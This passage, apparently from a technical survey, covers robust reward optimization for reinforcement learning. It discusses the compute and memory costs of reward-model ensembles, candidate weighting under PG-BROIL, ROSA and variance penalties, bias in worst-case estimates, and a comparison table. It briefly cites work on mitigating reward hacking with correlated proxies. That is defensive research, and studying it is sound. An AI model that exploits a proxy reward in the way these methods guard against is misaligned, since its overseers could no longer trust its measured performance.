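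Finding the candidates can take longer than optimizing against them. Brown and colleagues infer rewards from demonstrations with a sampler that solves the decision problem again for every reward function it proposes. It discards the first 500 samples and keeps every fifth one after that, so producing 2,000 candidates means solving the problem about 10,500 times. Bayesian REX, which PG-BROIL uses, avoids these repeated solutions by comparing the returns of recorded demonstrations. With linear rewards, each of its 20,000 sampling steps needs only a few dot products.

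### When each candidate is a large reward model

As a rule of thumb, running a language model takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training on that token takes about 6. Suppose the policy, the reference copy for the KL penalty and every reward model are the same size, and the policy makes one training pass over each answer. Each token then takes 2 operations per parameter to generate, 2 for the reference copy, 6 for training and 2 for each reward model. The total is 12 with one reward model, 20 with five and 50 with twenty.

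Running time should rise less steeply than these totals. The policy generates its tokens one at a time, which uses the hardware inefficiently, while a reward model can process a finished answer all at once. Generation may therefore remain the slowest step even with several reward models.

Memory is often the tighter limit. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter reward model takes 14 gigabytes, and five take 70. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces this by freezing one shared model and giving each ensemble member a small set of added weights, called an adapter. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has about 65,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix.

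Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) built their ensembles this way in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, with three rank-8 adapters on a Gemma model of 2 or 7 billion parameters. *Soft Specialists* (2026) trains ensembles of language models and notes that the added memory grows with the number of members times the rank. *Selective State-Space Adaptation and Retrieval for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compared different adapters at rank 16 and found that peak training memory varied by only about 5 percent, because the frozen model and its intermediate results took up most of that memory.

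Adapters save much less computation than memory. An adapter in an early layer changes the input to all the later layers, so each member needs its own pass through the shared model. The members can all run in parallel, but memory must then hold intermediate results for each one. When memory is short, *Soft Specialists* suggests processing the members in smaller groups.

The adapters in *Activated LoRA* (2025) can also save computation by reusing results that the base model has already stored for a text. Ordinary adapters have to process the text again. In the paper's tests, a base model wrote 256 tokens and each adapter then added a 16-token evaluation. Ordinary adapters caused a noticeable delay even for such short evaluations. In principle, an ensemble of activated reward adapters could share one base-model pass over an answer. They could not reuse the policy's own stored results, because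 training has changed the policy's weights.

The ensemble that needs the least compute puts several linear outputs on the last layer of one frozen model. As with the feature-count shortcut, scoring an answer takes one forward pass plus a dot product per candidate. However, the members share all their features, so they are likely to share many errors.

Using extra reward models doesn't always produce a better policy. Sun and colleagues used a larger reward model to score policies on prompts that test helpfulness. With an ensemble of three 2-billion-parameter reward models, the policy trained with the variance penalty scored 0.56, compared with 0.62 for ordinary PPO. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the variance penalty led to a score of 0.73, compared with 0.64 for ordinary PPO.

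Sun and colleagues got better results from the ensemble by having GPT-4 rescore a quarter of the policy's answers, chosen based on the ensemble's disagreement and the answers' influence on training. After they retrained the reward models and the policy, the scores rose to 0.83 and 0.91, compared with 0.69 and 0.79 when they relabeled a random quarter. The method requires GPT-4 labels and a second round of training, and the paper doesn't report how much these scores vary between training runs.

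### Reward weights are slopes

Any policy-level objective is a function $f$ of the expected returns $v_1, \dots, v_N$. By the chain rule, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta f(v_1, \dots, v_N) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial v_i}\, \nabla_\theta v_i$$

Each candidate's reward weight is therefore the slope of the objective with respect to that candidate's return. PG-BROIL's weights are a special case. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) applies the same formula to fairness between users. One of its objectives sums $v_i^{1-a}/(1-a)$ over users, where $v_i$ is user $i$'s return and $a$ sets the degree of fairness. The weight on user $i$ is then the slope $v_i^{-a}$, so at $a = 2$ a user with half the return of another gets four times the weight.

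A response-level rule trains on the value of $f$ for each answer, so the slope doesn't enter. We can still write the combined score as a weighted sum of the candidates' scores, with weights that depend on the answer. The minimum gives all the weight to the model with the lowest score. For the variance penalty with $N$ reward models, the weight of model $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\big(1 - c\,(r_i - \hat\mu)\big)$$

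These weights add up to 1, but some can be negative. Answer B in the ensemble section had scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 7. With $c = 0.5$, the four low scores get a weight of 0.32 each and the high score gets −0.28. The negative weight is why the penalized score, −0.68, was lower than all five scores.

### ROSA also favors rewards the policy fails

If every reward is 0 or 1, ROSA's weights favor the candidate reward functions under which the policy does badly, as a cautious method's weights do, even though ROSA counts only the best answer in a set.

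Let $p_k$ be the probability that one answer to a prompt succeeds under candidate $k$. All $n$ answers fail with probability $(1-p_k)^n$, and otherwise the best score is 1. The objective for this prompt and its gradient are therefore

$$J = \sum_k P(r_k)\big(1 - (1-p_k)^n\big)$$

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_k P(r_k)\, n(1-p_k)^{n-1}\, \nabla_\theta p_k$$

Since $p_k$ is also the expected return under candidate $k$, the reward weight is $P(r_k)\, n(1-p_k)^{n-1}$. With $n = 8$, the factor multiplying $P(r_k)$ is 3.8 at a success rate of 10 percent and 0.06 at 50 percent. At low success rates, $(1-p_k)^{n-1}$ is close to $e^{-(n-1)p_k}$, so ROSA weights the candidates much as PG-BROIL's entropic version does with $\lambda = 0$ and $\beta = n-1$.

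A large weight doesn't help if the policy never succeeds, because every answer then scores 0 and the weight has no gradient to multiply. If one parameter controls $p_k$ through the logistic function, the candidate's contribution to the update is proportional to $p_k(1-p_k)^n$. The contribution is largest at $p_k = 1/(n+1)$, or about 11 percent for $n = 8$.

With graded rewards, ROSA's weights depend on how often the policy does badly under a candidate, whereas CVaR's depend on how badly it does. The gray-region batch, with 40 crossings in 100 rollouts, shows the difference. Each rollout there either crosses or takes the detour, so the formula still applies if success means taking the better route under the candidate. The last column gives the weighted gain from crossing instead of taking the detour. A positive number means the update makes crossing more likely.

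| Weights by bonus $b$ | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 | Gain from crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | +7 |
| Soft-robust, $\lambda = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.96$ (exact) | 0.525 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | −246 |
| Entropic, $\lambda = 0$, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.27 | −131 |
| Policy-level minimum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −498 |
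| ROSA, $n = 2$ | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 | +19 |
| Separate normalisation, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.86 | 0.061 | 0.066 | +7 |

ROSA gives the −500 candidate less weight than its probability, because the policy already takes the detour in 60 percent of runs. Separate normalisation gives 86 percent of the weight to the candidate with a bonus of 0, under which the two routes differ in reward by only 2.

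### Choosing the worst candidate from noisy estimates

Methods that look for the worst candidate identify it from estimated returns, and the lowest estimate tends to be too low. Suppose two candidates have the same true return and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation $s$. The lower estimate is the average of the two minus half the gap between them. The gap has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$ and an average size of about $1.13s$, so the lower estimate is about $0.56s$ too low on average. With twenty such candidates, the lowest estimate is about $1.87s$ too low on average.

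Giving weight to the wrong candidate harms the policy, but this bias does no direct harm because the update uses only the gradient. If one candidate is truly worse by $0.5s$, independent errors make the other one look worse 36 percent of the time.

PG-BROIL scores the same rollouts under every candidate, so its errors are not independent. If a batch contains many good rollouts, the estimates may all be too high, which leaves their order unchanged. When every pair of errors has the same positive correlation $\rho$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At $\rho = 0.9$, it falls from $0.56s$ to $0.18s$ for two candidates and from $1.87s$ to $0.59s$ for twenty. The chance of picking the wrong candidate in the last example falls from 36 to 13 percent.

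In the gray-region task, sharing rollouts removes the problem because every estimated return depends on the same number, the fraction of rollouts that cross. If at least one crosses, the −500 candidate correctly has the lowest estimate.

In the two-answer task, sharing rollouts makes the bias worse. A batch with too many A answers raises one estimate and lowers the other by the same amount, so $\rho = -1$ and the bias is $0.80s$. With 100 rollouts from an even mix, $s$ is 0.05, and the estimated worst-case return averages 0.46 instead of 0.50.

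Linear rewards limit the bias from adding candidates. If three features have independent normal errors of size $s$ in their average totals, and each candidate's weight vector has length 1, the bias can't exceed about $1.6s$ for any number of candidates. By comparison, it would be about $3.4s$ with 2,000 independent estimates.

### How many rollouts a non-linear objective needs

*Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* (Bai, Agarwal and Aggarwal, 2021) studies this problem for concave functions of several expected returns. Its algorithm collects one set of rollouts to estimate the slopes and another to estimate the gradients. PG-BROIL uses one batch for both, which saves rollouts but lets the same chance errors affect both estimates.

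Even with separate rollouts, the gradient is biased, because the slope at a noisy estimate is not on average the slope at the true return. Bai and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{B}$, where $B$ is the number of rollouts used for the slopes. To get within $\epsilon$ of the best possible objective, their algorithm needs a number of rollouts of order

$$\frac{M^4 \sigma^2}{(1-\gamma)^8\, \epsilon^4}$$

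where $M$ is the number of rewards, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient estimate and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The bound is too loose for planning an experiment. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the discount term alone contributes a factor of $10^{16}$. It is more useful for showing how the cost grows, since a tenfold smaller $\epsilon$ requires 10,000 times as many rollouts.

Ganesh and Aggarwal reduce this factor to about 100, the best possible rate for ordinary reinforcement learning. They show that when an objective's slopes also change smoothly, the main part of the bias cancels and the rest shrinks as $1/B$. A standard natural policy gradient, which accounts for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's choices, then achieves the better rate.

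For less smooth objectives, multi-level Monte Carlo approximates a large batch while using few rollouts on average. The program draws a level $q$ with probability $2^{-q}$ and collects $2^q$ rollouts. It estimates the slopes once from all of them and once from the first half, multiplies the difference by $2^q$, and adds the result to the estimate from a single rollout. Multiplying by $2^q$ offsets the low probability of the high levels, so the final estimate equals, on average, the estimate from the largest batch allowed. With a maximum of 1,024 rollouts, an update uses about ten on average, but an occasional update needs all 1,024.

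Both papers assume that a small change in the returns causes only a small change in the slopes. PG-BROIL's entropic version satisfies this, although the slopes become more sensitive as $\beta$ grows. CVaR and the minimum don't, because their weights can jump, so the guarantees don't cover the main version of PG-BROIL. For any batch size, two returns can be so close that the program picks the wrong one almost half the time.

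Response-level rules don't have this bias, because the program has every reward model's score for each answer. It can compute the minimum exactly and average it over answers, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

ROSA also avoids the bias, even though its objective is non-linear in the success rates. In the estimator from *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, an answer gets credit under a binary candidate only if it is the only success in its set. The other $n-1$ answers all fail with probability $(1-p_k)^{n-1}$, and any of the $n$ answers could be the one that succeeds. The average weight is therefore $n(1-p_k)^{n-1}$, which is the correct value, and the method doesn't need to estimate $p_k$ to obtain it.

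No such estimator exists for the policy-level minimum. In the two-answer task, the average of any quantity computed from a fixed number of answers is a polynomial in $p$. The worst-case return is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, which has a kink at $1/2$, so no polynomial can equal it.

### The methods side by side

One further method avoids scoring a list of candidates. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a single proxy reward and guard against every reward that has a given correlation $r$ with it on the behaviour of a reference policy. They derive the worst such reward for any policy as a formula. If the proxy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the guaranteed gain over that policy, in standard deviations of the true reward, is

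$$r\,m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

Here $m$ is the new policy's average proxy reward, and $\chi^2$ measures how far its occupancy measure has moved from the reference policy's. With $m = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 2$, the guaranteed gain is 0.46 at $r = 0.9$. At $r = 0.5$ it is −0.37, so the new policy could be worse than the reference.

The program has no candidates to score, but it must estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state-action pair than the reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng find that robustness depends heavily on the accuracy of these estimates. The guarantee also fails if the new policy does something the reference policy never does, because the correlation places no limit on the reward there.

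In the table, $P_i$ is the probability of candidate $i$, $q_i$ is its share of the CVaR tail, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its scores across the answers to a prompt.

| Method | What it combines | Level | Weight of candidate $i$ | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Scores | Policy or response (equivalent) | $P_i$ | $N$ scores per rollout |
| BROIL | Expected returns | Policy | $\lambda P_i + (1-\lambda)\,q_i$ | $N$ more variables and constraints; needs known dynamics |
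| PG-BROIL with CVaR | Estimated returns | Policy | $\lambda P_i + (1-\lambda)\,q_i$ | $N$ scores and advantages per step; biased weights |
| PG-BROIL with entropic risk | Estimated returns | Policy | $\lambda P_i + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{P_i e^{-\beta v_i}}{\sum_j P_j e^{-\beta v_j}}$ | Same scores; bias shrinks faster with batch size |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Estimated returns | Policy | 1 for the worst-off group, otherwise 0 | $N$ reward models; biased weights |
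| Ensemble minimum | Scores of one answer | Response | 1 for the lowest score, otherwise 0 | $N$ reward models |
| Ensemble variance penalty | Scores of one answer | Response | $\frac{1}{N}\big(1 - c\,(r_i - \hat\mu)\big)$ | $N$ reward models |
| GDPO, before the batch step | Normalised scores | Response, scaled within each prompt | $P_i/\sigma_i$ | $N$ scores per answer |
| ROSA with binary rewards | Best score in a set, for each candidate | Set of $n$ answers | $P_i\, n(1-p_i)^{n-1}$ | $N \times n$ scores per prompt |
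| Correlated proxies | All rewards with correlation $r$ | Policy | 1 for the current worst reward | Estimated visit ratios; no list to score |
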